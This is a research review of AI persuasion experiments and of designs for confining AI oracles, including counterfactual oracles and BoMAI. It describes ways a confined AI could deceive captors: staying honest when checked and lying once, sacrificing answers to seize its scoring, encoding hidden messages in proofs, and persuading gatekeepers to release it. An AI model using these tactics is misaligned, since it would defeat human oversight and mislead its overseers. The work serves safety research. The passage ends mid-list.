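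The small effect of personalisation weakens the case for protecting captors by withholding information about them. A system trained on human writing may be able to persuade a stranger quite well by using many relevant facts, without knowing anything about that person. But the study does not show that personal knowledge is useless, because matching an argument to someone's age and politics is very different from learning over several months what one guard fears or regrets.

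### True claims, false claims and a truth constraint

The techniques that made AI more persuasive in the *Science* study also made its claims less accurate. Readers seem to be poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up (correlation of 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues also found that false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

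In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured how much harm deceptive persuasion could do on questions with definite answers. They recruited 1,242 people, some to take a ten-question quiz and others to persuade them. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

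Quiz takers working alone answered 70% of the questions correctly. The score rose to 82% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answers and fell to 55% when it argued for the wrong ones, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing between two possible answers. The human persuaders had a smaller effect in both directions, with scores of 78% and 62%. The quiz takers had a financial reason to be careful, and the researchers had warned them that their partner might not be helpful.

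It is less clear why Claude did better. Liu and colleagues found that it wrote about five times as much as the human persuaders and used more words of extreme certainty, such as "completely". They suggested that its confident tone helped. But in the contests with debaters, AI used fewer such words than people did and still won. Confidence may help more on a quick quiz question than in a longer discussion of policy.

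In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether truth has a natural advantage in persuasion. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o.

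| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |

When the AI was not told to be accurate, it was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. People it had encouraged to believe the theory also rated its arguments more highly, and gained more trust in AI, than people it had encouraged to doubt the theory. When it was told to be accurate, it became roughly two-thirds less effective at misleading people, but its ability to correct false beliefs hardly changed. Part of the drop came from cases in which the AI never argued for the theory, sometimes because the accurate facts it presented led it to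 argue the opposite side.

This result is encouraging for developers, but a captor cannot rely on it in the same way, because a confined AI with aims of its own might ignore the instruction. Even an obedient model could mislead. When the constrained model did argue for a conspiracy theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect, apparently by paltering, or misleading people with true statements.

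The fourth experiment tested newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 increased belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote them and often argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently train a model to resist this kind of request. But GPT-5.2 was refusing to mislead people on someone else's behalf, which doesn't guarantee that a system would refuse to mislead its captors to serve its own aims.

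False beliefs created in these conversations were easy to correct. In the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. Belief then fell to about six points below where it had started. The researchers had checked the claims and knew what to correct. A captor may have nobody who can do this, and would need the correction before acting on what the system had said.

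### When readers catch the AI misleading them

Liu and colleagues estimated that people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human persuader's on the first quiz question, and that this gap shrank by about one point per question. Almost all the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Human persuaders showed no similar decline.

Some quiz takers remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while an AI argued for the wrong one. Afterwards, the rate at which they followed the AI's advice fell from 72.6% to 60.5% for Claude and from 67.0% to 57.4% for DeepSeek v3. Catching a human persuader in the same way made almost no difference. This analysis was exploratory, and the people who caught the AI may have differed from the others, but it suggests that readers are less forgiving of an AI's mistakes than of a person's.

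Captors could use this by mixing in questions whose answers they already know, since someone who has seen a system argue confidently for a falsehood is likely to trust it less afterwards. But the quiz persuaders argued for wrong answers at random, even on easy questions where they were likely to be caught. A confined AI could avoid raising suspicion by answering honestly whenever its captors could check and deceiving them only once, on a question they couldn't check.

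Even after people caught Claude misleading them, they still followed its advice more than half the time. That may have been reasonable, since the advice was often right, but a captor would probably want to be much more cautious with a system that had tried to mislead them.

### The dispute over effects outside the laboratory

The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) draws on dozens of the institute's studies with more than 80,000 participants. It finds that AI systems can outperform human experts in short text conversations, but notes that examples of people using AI for recruitment or propaganda do not show how effective those uses are. The review also mentions an incident in the summer of 2026 in which a model tried to persuade an open-source software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused, according to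 Pinsent Masons.

Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI had superhuman powers of persuasion, they should have been visible in the American midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that, and then did worse than the polls had predicted. One campaign used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, but only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied. Of those, 10% to 20% kept talking for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand people targeted.

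The election result is weak evidence about how persuasive conversation is. Most of the money went on advertisements, which cannot answer objections, and many things other than persuasion can make polls wrong. The response rate is more informative because it shows that almost nobody gave the chatbot a chance to persuade them. Tadepalli's explanation is that volunteers in experiments, unlike people elsewhere, have already agreed to pay attention. Simon also sees attention as a bottleneck, but cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

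*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) supports this explanation with a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three chatbots. One secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally over eight weeks. The other two were ordinary chatbots, but users of one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

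Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, took a broader view of persuasion that included building relationships and capturing attention. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch guessed that current systems were between an average person and an average professional in persuasiveness. Linch gave more weight to the systems' apparent lack of impact than to the experiments, and objected that the donation experiment involved fractions of a pound, so its results might not predict larger gifts.

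However, experiments may underestimate what an AI could do if nobody restricted its methods. In one case, researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts lied freely about who they were, claiming for example to be a trauma counsellor, which ethical experiments do not normally allow. According to Linch, they ranked in the 98th percentile of persuaders, while contractors in a test by OpenAI had placed arguments by the same model, GPT-4o, at around the 78th. The two measures are not directly comparable.

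Linch argues in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026) that AI's social influence is within the human range today but is reasonably likely to exceed it soon. The experiments cannot settle this, partly because they lag behind the technology. Hackenburg and colleagues ran their last test conversations in May 2026, and the newest models they tested, including GPT-5.4, already have successors.

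### From paid volunteers to a gatekeeper

The main explanation for AI's weak effects on elections does not apply to a confined AI, because its captor is already reading its messages. In this respect confinement is more like a laboratory experiment than an election campaign, so Kalla's open conversation is a better guide than the eight weeks of hidden persuasion. The hidden version is still relevant to a system that does useful work and slips in arguments for its own trustworthiness. Its small effect suggests that persuasion of this kind would be slow, at least if the subject came up only now and then.

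A gatekeeper would also know that the system might be trying to persuade them, which would help them resist. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing an AI's persuasive intent reduced its effect by an estimated two points or more on each of the 60 British policy issues studied. A simple label reduced it much less. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short lesson also offered some protection. Members of the public received these warnings only once, and a professional could receive far more training. But Claude still misled the quiz takers after they had received a mild warning.

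Knowing that the writer is an AI may make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. All of them were writing to an AI, but the researchers told some that their partner was human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in trying to persuade a machine whose views they thought were fixed. A gatekeeper may feel the same, so one who reads silently without forming objections could be more vulnerable than one who argues.

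Knowledge of the subject seems to protect people a little. In the policy experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The quiz and conspiracy experiments suggest that the danger is greatest when readers cannot check what they are told, as is often the case for an AI's captors.

The largest difference between participants and gatekeepers is that gatekeepers can follow a fixed policy, while the participants were reporting opinions they were free to change. The captor in the earlier example was 20% sure that the system was safe and had to be 90% sure to release it. If a 13-point shift in agreement meant a 13-point rise in probability, one conversation would leave the captor at 33%, and they would still refuse. The two scales are not equivalent, but the gap is so wide that the average effects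 in these experiments give little reason to expect a release after one short conversation. However, a captor who is 33% sure might agree to smaller requests, such as longer messages or more computing time.

Some people are also persuaded far more than the average. In the first conspiracy experiment, 7% of those who heard the case for a theory became at least 40 points more confident in it. As an illustration, if each gatekeeper had an independent 7% chance of changing their mind that much, a system that could approach 20 of them would have about a 77% chance of finding at least one who did. Captors should therefore focus more on the most persuadable person who can release the system than on a typical member of staff.

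People's opinions may not predict their actions well. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, the earlier paper *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be unrelated, and that conversations full of information were less effective at producing political action. A gatekeeper might therefore come to agree with the system and still obey the rules, or do what it asks without being convinced. In the donation experiment, participants rated the AI well above the canvassers for helping them plan what to do and for building up from small commitments. These ratings were only impressions, but a captor should watch for both tactics.

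High stakes should make a gatekeeper more careful, but no experiment has had stakes close to those of releasing an AI. The quiz offered small rewards for accuracy, and the donation experiment put £1 at risk. There were too few role-play games with large bets to show whether higher stakes make gatekeepers more careful.

People who have a reason to resist do not always succeed. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about AISI's research, describes social deduction games in which 16,000 people interacted with AI systems. The rules rewarded players for keeping information secret if their partner was an AI, but the systems were better than humans at getting it out of them. A player who mistook the AI for a person had no reason to be careful, whereas a gatekeeper could not make that mistake. Still, a gatekeeper who has firmly decided not to release the system could easily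 tell it things that would help its next attempt.

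## Does limiting what the system can say make it safe?

Captors who doubt they could resist a persuasive AI can restrict what it can say. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered this approach in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), a paper about oracles, which are confined AIs that may only answer questions. They warned that an advanced oracle "can literally offer us the world" and that even altruistic captors could be tempted, since it could offer a world without poverty or disease. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, list two proposed controls on communication. Captors can limit an oracle to answering yes or no, and they can reset it after each question so that it cannot use many conversations to persuade the same reader.

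### Questions that people could answer themselves

Yampolskiy's confinement protocol restricts the questions too. Captors may ask only "safe questions", which people could answer without the AI if they had enough time. For example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer that seem equally promising, and each would take three years to develop and test. The AI gives a one-bit answer saying which to try first. Yampolskiy argued that this answer could only speed up the work, because humanity would get the cure either way.

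That isn't quite true of a hostile system. Suppose exactly one of the two cures works. A scientist who chooses between them by tossing a coin will have the working cure after 4.5 years on average. An honest AI cuts this to three years, but one that always names the wrong cure raises it to six.

Asking the AI becomes more useful as the number of options grows. With 32 candidates that each take a year to test, a scientist working alone needs 16.5 years on average to find the right one. A right answer from the AI reduces this to one year, while a deliberately wrong one raises it only to 17, because the scientist discovers the mistake after a year and moves on to the other candidates. Asking saves time on average as long as the AI is right more than one time in 32, the success rate of a random guess.

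The damage is limited here because every permitted answer leads to an experiment the scientist was already willing to run, and because failures are minor and obvious. If one of the 32 candidates seemed to work but harmed patients years later, the AI could choose it with only five bits. Yampolskiy wanted a group of experts to review each question beforehand, and their most important job would be to find such options.

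Yampolskiy also proposed graded levels of communication, with tighter restrictions on what enters and leaves the box at higher levels. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a procedure in which captors start at a high level. If that level proves safe for a set period, they reset the system to its initial state and move down one level, repeating this until they reach the level they want.

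Harmless behavior at one level of restriction is weak evidence that a system will be safe at the next. An unsafe system that can only answer yes or no may have no opportunity to do harm, so it will behave just like a safe one. Captors who have received good one-word answers for a year will be tempted to move to the next level quickly, and a system trying to get a wider channel would have strong reason to answer well until they did.

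### What a reset removes

Resetting a system restores it to an earlier state, so it forgets the conversation. A 2015 technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute describes checkpoint-and-restart protocols as a way to limit how much a system retains of the information people give it with a task. An AI that had spent an hour learning what a particular guard fears would lose that knowledge after a reset.

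Resetting an oracle erases its memory but not its captors' memories. If it persuades a reader that its confinement is cruel, the reader may still think so after the reset. Captors also give the oracle information from before the reset when they include earlier answers in a new question. And copies that start from the same state tend to reason alike, so they can pursue the same plan without remembering it. For example, if an oracle tends to favour whichever option gives computers more control of a factory, its answers will keep pushing in that direction after every reset.

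Even the technical part is difficult. Babcock's slides for *The AGI Containment Problem* list malicious programs that hide in a graphics card, a USB device or a hard disk's controller, where they can survive a restart or reinstall themselves after removal. A secure reset would have to cover every component that can store data.

### A list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worked out a more exact version of the restricted channel, called the low-bandwidth oracle. As a worst case, they assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it values escape above any other result, and that at least one possible message would eventually lead to its release. An oracle free to write anything would send that message. A low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a list, L, of messages that its captors have written and believe are safe. If the captors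 want more general answers, they can estimate K, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and permit every message shorter than K.

The list and the reward together define the question. Suppose L names 32 companies, and the captors want to know whose shares will do best over the next week. At the end of the week, they rank the companies and give the oracle a reward of (32 − rank) / 31. It earns 1 for naming the best performer, about 0.97 for the second best and 0 for the worst.

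Captors can also ask questions whose answers are hard to judge in isolation. To learn which of several research projects is most promising, they could fund the oracle's pick and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its pick did. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow the comparison to be entirely subjective, which makes the method flexible but gives the oracle a reason to name a project that will impress the judges, even if another is more valuable.

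Armstrong and O'Rourke consider it crucial that the oracle care only about the reward for its next answer. Otherwise, it might sacrifice some answers to gain control over later ones. Suppose an oracle gets one point for each right answer, can answer 60% of questions correctly, and tries to maximise its total over 200 questions. Honest work would earn it 120 points on average. It could instead use the first 20 answers, earning nothing for them, to manipulate its captors into letting it control its scoring. If it succeeded, it would get full marks on the remaining 180. If it failed, it could still answer those questions honestly, so the plan has a higher expected score than honest work if its chance of success is more than one in six. An oracle that cares only about its next answer would have no reason to give up that reward for later ones.

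*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) describes a building that would enforce such a limit physically. The operator sits in a sealed glass room inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum between each layer and the next, and reads the AI's screen through the glass. The operator sends the AI observations and rewards by blocking laser beams. The doors unlock only after the operator ends the session by blocking a different beam. If the pressure in either vacuum rises before the session ends, the computer's memory is wiped and explosives destroy the whole structure. The paper rates this arrangement as much less dangerous for the operator than coal mining.

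An AI that cares only about rewards within the session gains nothing from events outside the room, because the session ends before the operator can cause any. But the operator still leaves knowing what the AI wrote, so the room protects the world only if training has produced an AI that doesn't care what happens after the session.

### Answers that make themselves true

People act on a low-bandwidth oracle's answer, which can change the result they asked it to predict. Suppose they ask which of two companies' shares will rise more in a week, and that without any announcement company A's would rise 5% and company B's 4%. If naming a company attracts enough buyers to add half a percentage point, B would still finish behind A, so the oracle does best to name A. If it adds three points, naming B would make B rise 7% and overtake A. The oracle would then earn the full reward for either answer,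 so the reward would not determine which one it gives.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving". The list includes a blank answer, ∅, which means that the oracle stays silent. A question has the property if the answer with the highest expected reward when the oracle stays silent is also the answer with the highest expected reward when it speaks:

argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′))

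Here o is the oracle's actual output, R(o′) is the reward for an answer o′, E is the expected value, and argmax picks the answer that maximizes it. When the condition holds, announcing the answer does not change which answer is best. The low-bandwidth oracle then gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer.

The most dangerous questions let an oracle cause an unlikely event by predicting it. If asked which of 32 banks will fail this month, an oracle could name a sound one and start a run on it. The most accurate answer is the bank most likely to fail once named, which may not be the weakest. If regulators would rescue any bank it named, the oracle would do better to name one they could not save. Choosing one of 32 banks takes only five bits, so a very short answer could do more damage than a long conversation about a subject like geology.

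### Safe answers, unsafe combinations

A five-bit answer consists of five choices between two possibilities, so there are 32 possible answers. Two such answers allow 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, and captors who have checked each of the 32 answers on its own have not checked those combinations.

A factory might have 32 cooling valves arranged in pairs, so that each valve has a backup. If engineers ask an oracle which valve to close for maintenance, any single answer is safe. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of two answers, 32 close a valve and then its backup, which stops the cooling in that part of the factory. Random answers would do this about 3% of the time, but an oracle that chose its answers to cause damage could do it every time. The engineers can prevent this by reopening the first valve before they ask about the second.

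Armstrong and O'Rourke give a similar rule for dividing a question between oracles. Suppose captors trust no message longer than five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the other five. If they can verify the first half on its own, they can reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second. If they can judge only the complete answer, neither oracle will have been rewarded when the captors read it, and each could supply half of a dangerous message that gets them both released. A commenter on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's LessWrong post about the work, suggested that separate oracles might favour one another's release anyway, in which case settling the first reward early would not be enough.

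The number of possible combinations of answers soon exceeds what anyone can review. At a minute each, a person could check all 1,024 pairs of answers in about 17 hours. Six answers allow more than a billion combinations, which would take about 2,000 years to check.

Even so, a few short answers carry far less information than ordinary conversation. An AI that writes 40 words a minute for half of a two-hour chat produces 2,400 words. A common estimate for English prose is about one bit per character, so at six characters a word, including spaces, those words carry about 14,400 bits.

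| Channel | Bits | Possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 1 | 2 |
| One answer from a list of 32 | 5 | 32 |
| Two answers from the list | 10 | 1,024 |
| Twenty answers from the list | 100 | About 1 followed by 30 zeros |
| A two-hour chat | About 14,400 | A number with more than 4,300 digits |

An oracle that gave one five-bit answer a day would take almost eight years to send as much as the chat. But captors who automate their questions could lose this protection without noticing. A computer can request a file by asking whether its first bit is a 1, then whether its second bit is, and so on. A one-kilobyte program has 8,192 bits, so an oracle that answered one yes-or-no question a second could send it in about two and a quarter hours.

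Captors therefore need to limit the system's total output as well as each answer. Turchin (2021) similarly argued that confinement in general may work if people use the system only a limited number of times. Captors can also write all their questions in advance, so that one answer cannot influence what they ask next. This makes the oracle less useful, because a good follow-up question often depends on the previous answer.

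### How long is the shortest dangerous message?

A captor would need to know the value of K to permit every message shorter than K, and nobody knows it. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) say in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* that the strictest form of containment should stop a system from sending anything complex enough for social engineering, the manipulation of people to get past security. They leave the question of how much information could safely pass to later research.

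Experiments can set an upper bound on K, but not a lower bound. In the one-sentence games on LessWrong, some gatekeepers spared the AI after a message of about 500 characters, so a message of that length can sometimes persuade a gatekeeper to let the AI send another, at least when nothing is at stake. If every AI player had failed, we would have learned only that those players did not find a message that worked. A more capable system might find an even shorter message that works.

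Length may also be the wrong measure, because a message's effect depends on what its readers already know and are ready to do. "Build design 17" is short, but it could start years of work if the readers have a thousand-page plan for design 17. If the AI wrote that plan in an earlier session, captors who count only those three words will badly underestimate what it has sent them. K therefore varies between captors, and over time for the same captor.

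A yes-or-no answer lets the system choose between the captor's two planned responses, so the captor is only as safe as the worse one. Even if both are tolerable, the combined result of many answers may not be. Twenty yes-or-no answers about a laboratory's priorities would let the system choose among more than a million combinations of policies, including some the staff would have rejected had they seen them written out in full.

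*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) argues more broadly that no general procedure could guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, even if people could write down a perfect set of control strategies. It bases this on Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

Captors can still check a list of 32 answers, because a problem with no general solution can have many easy cases. The objection is stronger if the oracle's answer is itself a program the captors intend to run. They would then have to accept only the kinds of program they know how to analyse.

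### The cost in usefulness

An oracle limited to multiple-choice answers can choose only from the options its captors list. It can say which of 32 known compounds to test, but it can't suggest a new one or explain its choice. Adding "none of these" would at least let it reject a bad set of options. Because of these limits, Babcock's slides class a small number of multiple-choice questions as an expensive strategy. Captors would use it only for what the slides call heavy containment, when they require a provable guarantee.

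Inconvenient restrictions can also make containment less safe. Babcock and colleagues worried that researchers would tolerate a containment system up to a point, then break something essential to its security to get around a restriction. In a laboratory that allows only one-word answers, for example, staff might ask for "just a sentence" whenever a deadline approaches. A looser rule that people follow could protect them better than a strict one that they evade, so captors should decide in advance who may relax a limit and on what grounds.

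### Answers that a computer can check

Limiting what the oracle can say makes it much less of a sacrifice in usefulness when the questions are mathematical, because a computer can check a long answer without anyone reading it. The captors write the statement, the oracle supplies a formal proof, and the captors see only whether a checking program accepted it. They receive one bit however long the proof is, and the oracle cannot get a false statement accepted if the checker has no flaws.

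People already use theorem provers, programs that check formal proofs, to verify software and hardware in which mistakes would have serious consequences. A proof oracle could therefore be valuable. Sarma and Hay contrast theorem provers with computer algebra systems, which calculate results such as integrals. They see computer algebra systems as primitive oracles for mathematics and recommend integrating them more closely with theorem provers. When they wrote, constructing a formal proof was often harder than doing rigorous mathematics by hand, but an oracle that writes the proofs would do most of that work.

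They also warned that a more general AI could exploit flaws in a mathematical component to manipulate its user, for instance by giving answers that are hard to verify. Captors should therefore use a simple checker and keep it where the oracle cannot alter it.

Some long answers are fairly safe for people to read because the oracle has almost no choice about what they contain. Suppose captors multiply two secret primes and ask the oracle for the smaller one. The answer might have 300 digits, or about 1,000 bits, but only one number is right, and a computer can confirm it by division. The oracle can only give that number or fail to. The general principle, as given in Babcock's slides, is that information is safer to look at when the system has less direct control over it.

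A proof gives an oracle more freedom to hide messages. If either of two steps would work at 50 places in the proof, the oracle could encode a 50-bit message in its choices. Babcock and colleagues suggest adding noise to outputs to destroy hidden messages, but random changes would usually invalidate a proof. Captors who want to read a proof could first have a simple program rewrite it in a standard form, which would remove many of the arbitrary choices.

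The oracle can also mislead by withholding proofs. If captors submit 32 statements, it can choose which true ones to prove, and might withhold a proof that a rival system is secure. Captors should not take a missing proof as evidence that a statement is false unless they have reason to think the oracle tried to prove it.

Captors cannot use this method for questions that have no formal statement to prove, such as whether a treaty would hold.

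## Can the system be given no reason to persuade?

An oracle could forecast whether a treaty will hold, even though a computer cannot prove it, and people could later check how accurate the forecast was. But people act on forecasts, so an oracle that stood to gain from their actions might choose its answer to influence them. Low-bandwidth oracles limit this danger by restricting the possible answers. Other designs let the system write at length but are meant to ensure that it gains nothing by influencing its captors.

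### A reward for answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed the counterfactual oracle, which can earn a reward only if nobody reads its answer. It is still useful because it has to answer before it knows whether anyone will. A question goes as follows:

1. The captors ask about some quantity, F, that a computer will later be able to look up, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle writes its answer, o.
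3. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure, E, and it has a small probability, such as 1%.
4. If there is no erasure, the captors give the oracle a reward of zero, shut it down, and only then read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. A computer waits until it can look up F, then rewards the oracle according to its accuracy.

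The reward is therefore

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there is not, and S is the score for accuracy. The score should be a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets the highest score on average by reporting the expected value of F, the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. A common choice is S(F, o) = −(F − o)².

Suppose a company has a 60% chance of a profit of 10 and a 40% chance of a profit of 20, so its expected profit is 14. An answer of 14 scores −24 on average, while 10 scores −40 and 20 scores −60. Many natural-looking rules are not proper in this sense. If the captors subtracted the distance between answer and result, the oracle would lose an average of 4.8 points by answering 14 and only 4 by answering 10, so it would score better by answering 10.

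To find the oracle's best answer, write 𝔼 for expected value and a vertical bar for "given that". The oracle's expected reward is

𝔼(R) = P(E) × 𝔼(S(F, o) | E) + (1 − P(E)) × 0

The random draw fixes P(E), so the oracle cannot change it. Multiplying every score by 1% makes the rewards smaller but leaves the same answer on top. The oracle therefore does best to maximise its expected score given an erasure, and because the scoring rule is proper, it does so by answering

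o = 𝔼(F | E)

The oracle answers with the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. It cannot raise its score by influencing F, because an unread answer has no influence. It also gains nothing by persuading a reader to release it, since its reward is already zero by the time anyone reads the answer.

Such an oracle can, at least in theory, safely give much longer answers than a low-bandwidth one. Captors can ask many questions at once and add up the scores. They can also ask for the most likely of several outcomes and its probability. Suppose a storm has a 50% chance of reaching port A, 30% of reaching port B and 20% of reaching port C. The oracle names a port and a probability, o, and scores 2o − o² if the storm reaches that port and −o² if it does not. Naming port A with its true probability of 50% scores 0.25 on average. Naming port B with its true probability of 30% scores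 only 0.09 on average, as does naming port A with an exaggerated probability of 90%.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had described much the same idea, under the name "counterfactual oversight", for training a system to imitate a person. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* connects the two ideas to each other and to supervised learning, a standard method in which a model learns by comparing its answers with known results. *problems with counterfactual oracles* likewise separates training episodes, in which only a secure computer receives the output, from use episodes, in which people read it and the model learns nothing.

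### What happens when people read the forecast

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. If people did read it, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone read them. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not, because it was predicting the profits companies would have made if nobody had read the forecasts.

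Company 20, for example, makes a profit of 6 if no one reads the forecast. If the oracle publishes a forecast of o, the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o, or 4.2 + 0.6o.

| Published forecast for company 20 | Resulting profit | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would give 10.5, the only forecast that would come true once published. But some questions, like the earlier one about two companies' shares, have more than one self-fulfilling answer, and the oracle could choose whichever suited it. A counterfactual oracle has no such choice, because only one thing will happen if it stays silent.

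The drawback is that the captors learn only what would happen without the forecast. Someone who knew the formula for company 20 could work out that a forecast of 6 means a profit of 7.8, but real captors seldom know how readers will react. The forecast differs most from the actual outcome when it has the most influence. Suppose an oracle predicts 50,000 deaths from an epidemic, and the government responds so well that only 5,000 people die. The forecast was useful as a warning, but anyone who used it to plan hospital beds would have provided far too many.

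### Questions that break the design

A computer has to score the answer without human help. Captors who ask whether a medical treatment will work must therefore be prepared to test it if the answer is erased, even though they will have learned nothing from the oracle. If they ask about 1,000 treatments and each answer has a separate 1% chance of being erased, they will have to test about ten. But they cannot ask for a good reactor design unless they have a program that can score designs. The oracle also has no incentive to be honest in any part of its answer that the computer does not score, such as an explanation for the reader.

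Learning is slow if erasures are rare. At a rate of 1%, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scores. Captors can hide more answers while they train it, but then they have fewer to use.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn captors not to ask another oracle the same question after an erasure. Suppose an erasure hides the forecast for company 20, and the captors ask a replacement oracle, which forecasts 6. They read this forecast, and the profit becomes 7.8. If the original oracle predicts that they will do this, its best answer is about 7.8 instead of 6, and its reward again depends on a message that people read. Two laboratories with separate oracles could cause the same problem for each other. They could avoid it by sharing one random draw, so that both answers are hidden or both are published.

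After an erasure, captors should behave as they would if they had no oracle. If a laboratory stopped work whenever an answer was erased, its oracle would correctly forecast no progress, and that forecast would be useless on most days, when the answer is not erased.

### An agent whose interests end at the door

Many useful requests, such as one for a promising research plan, need a human to judge the answer. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed an AI for such tasks called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It is "myopic" because it tries to maximize only its reward in the current session, or episode.

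*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* places BoMAI in a sealed glass-and-concrete room. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and if the operator opens the door early, every remaining step earns zero. BoMAI's rewards are final before the operator can act on anything it wrote, so money, allies or freedom would not increase them.

However, BoMAI has every reason to impress the operator because it depends on the operator's good opinion, unlike the counterfactual oracle, which gains nothing from a reader's approval. BoMAI's design is meant to remove the motive to seek release, but it leaves the motive to persuade.

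BoMAI must also believe that events outside are useless to it, and it has to learn how its world works. It could believe that its reward is whatever the operator enters, or that its reward is whatever number is stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit all the evidence, but they lead to different plans. An AI with the second belief might trick the operator into doing something after leaving the room that would later change the stored number.

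Cohen and colleagues address this by making BoMAI favour models of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to represent the outside world as well as the room, so it should need more memory. If each extra memory cell halves a model's initial weight, a model that needs ten more cells than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. If both predict equally well, evidence will not change that ratio.

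Given a room that leaks no information and a computer that nobody has tampered with, their proof rests on two main assumptions:

- The true world is among the models that BoMAI considers. To guarantee this, it might have to consider every world that a computer could simulate, which makes the algorithm hopelessly impractical.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that gives BoMAI a reason to influence the outside world needs more memory than the true model.

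To show that the memory assumption could be tested, Cohen and colleagues compared neural networks that had done well on ten simulated control tasks. Tasks with more variables generally needed wider networks, from 8 units up to 1,600. But two versions of a walking task with the same number of variables needed different widths, 400 and 1,600 units, so the number of variables was not the only factor. Cohen and colleagues did not claim that this settled the question.

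Cohen and colleagues proved that, with a severe enough penalty on memory, BoMAI will almost certainly reach an episode after which it never again uses a model that makes outside events worth influencing. It will also eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some early episodes so that it can learn from them. They didn't prove when the safe period begins, but they argued informally that BoMAI would be safe well before that episode. They expected it to learn that opening the door ends its rewards, and to learn this long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

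### What the forum discussion found

Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019) offered prizes for good criticism of an earlier version of the paper. That version called the AI "benign". Wei Dai won $20 for objecting to the word, arguing that such an AI would manipulate the operator's mind to get the maximum reward if it could. The published paper says "unambitious" instead.

Commenters saw several ways in which this could make BoMAI useless or harmful:

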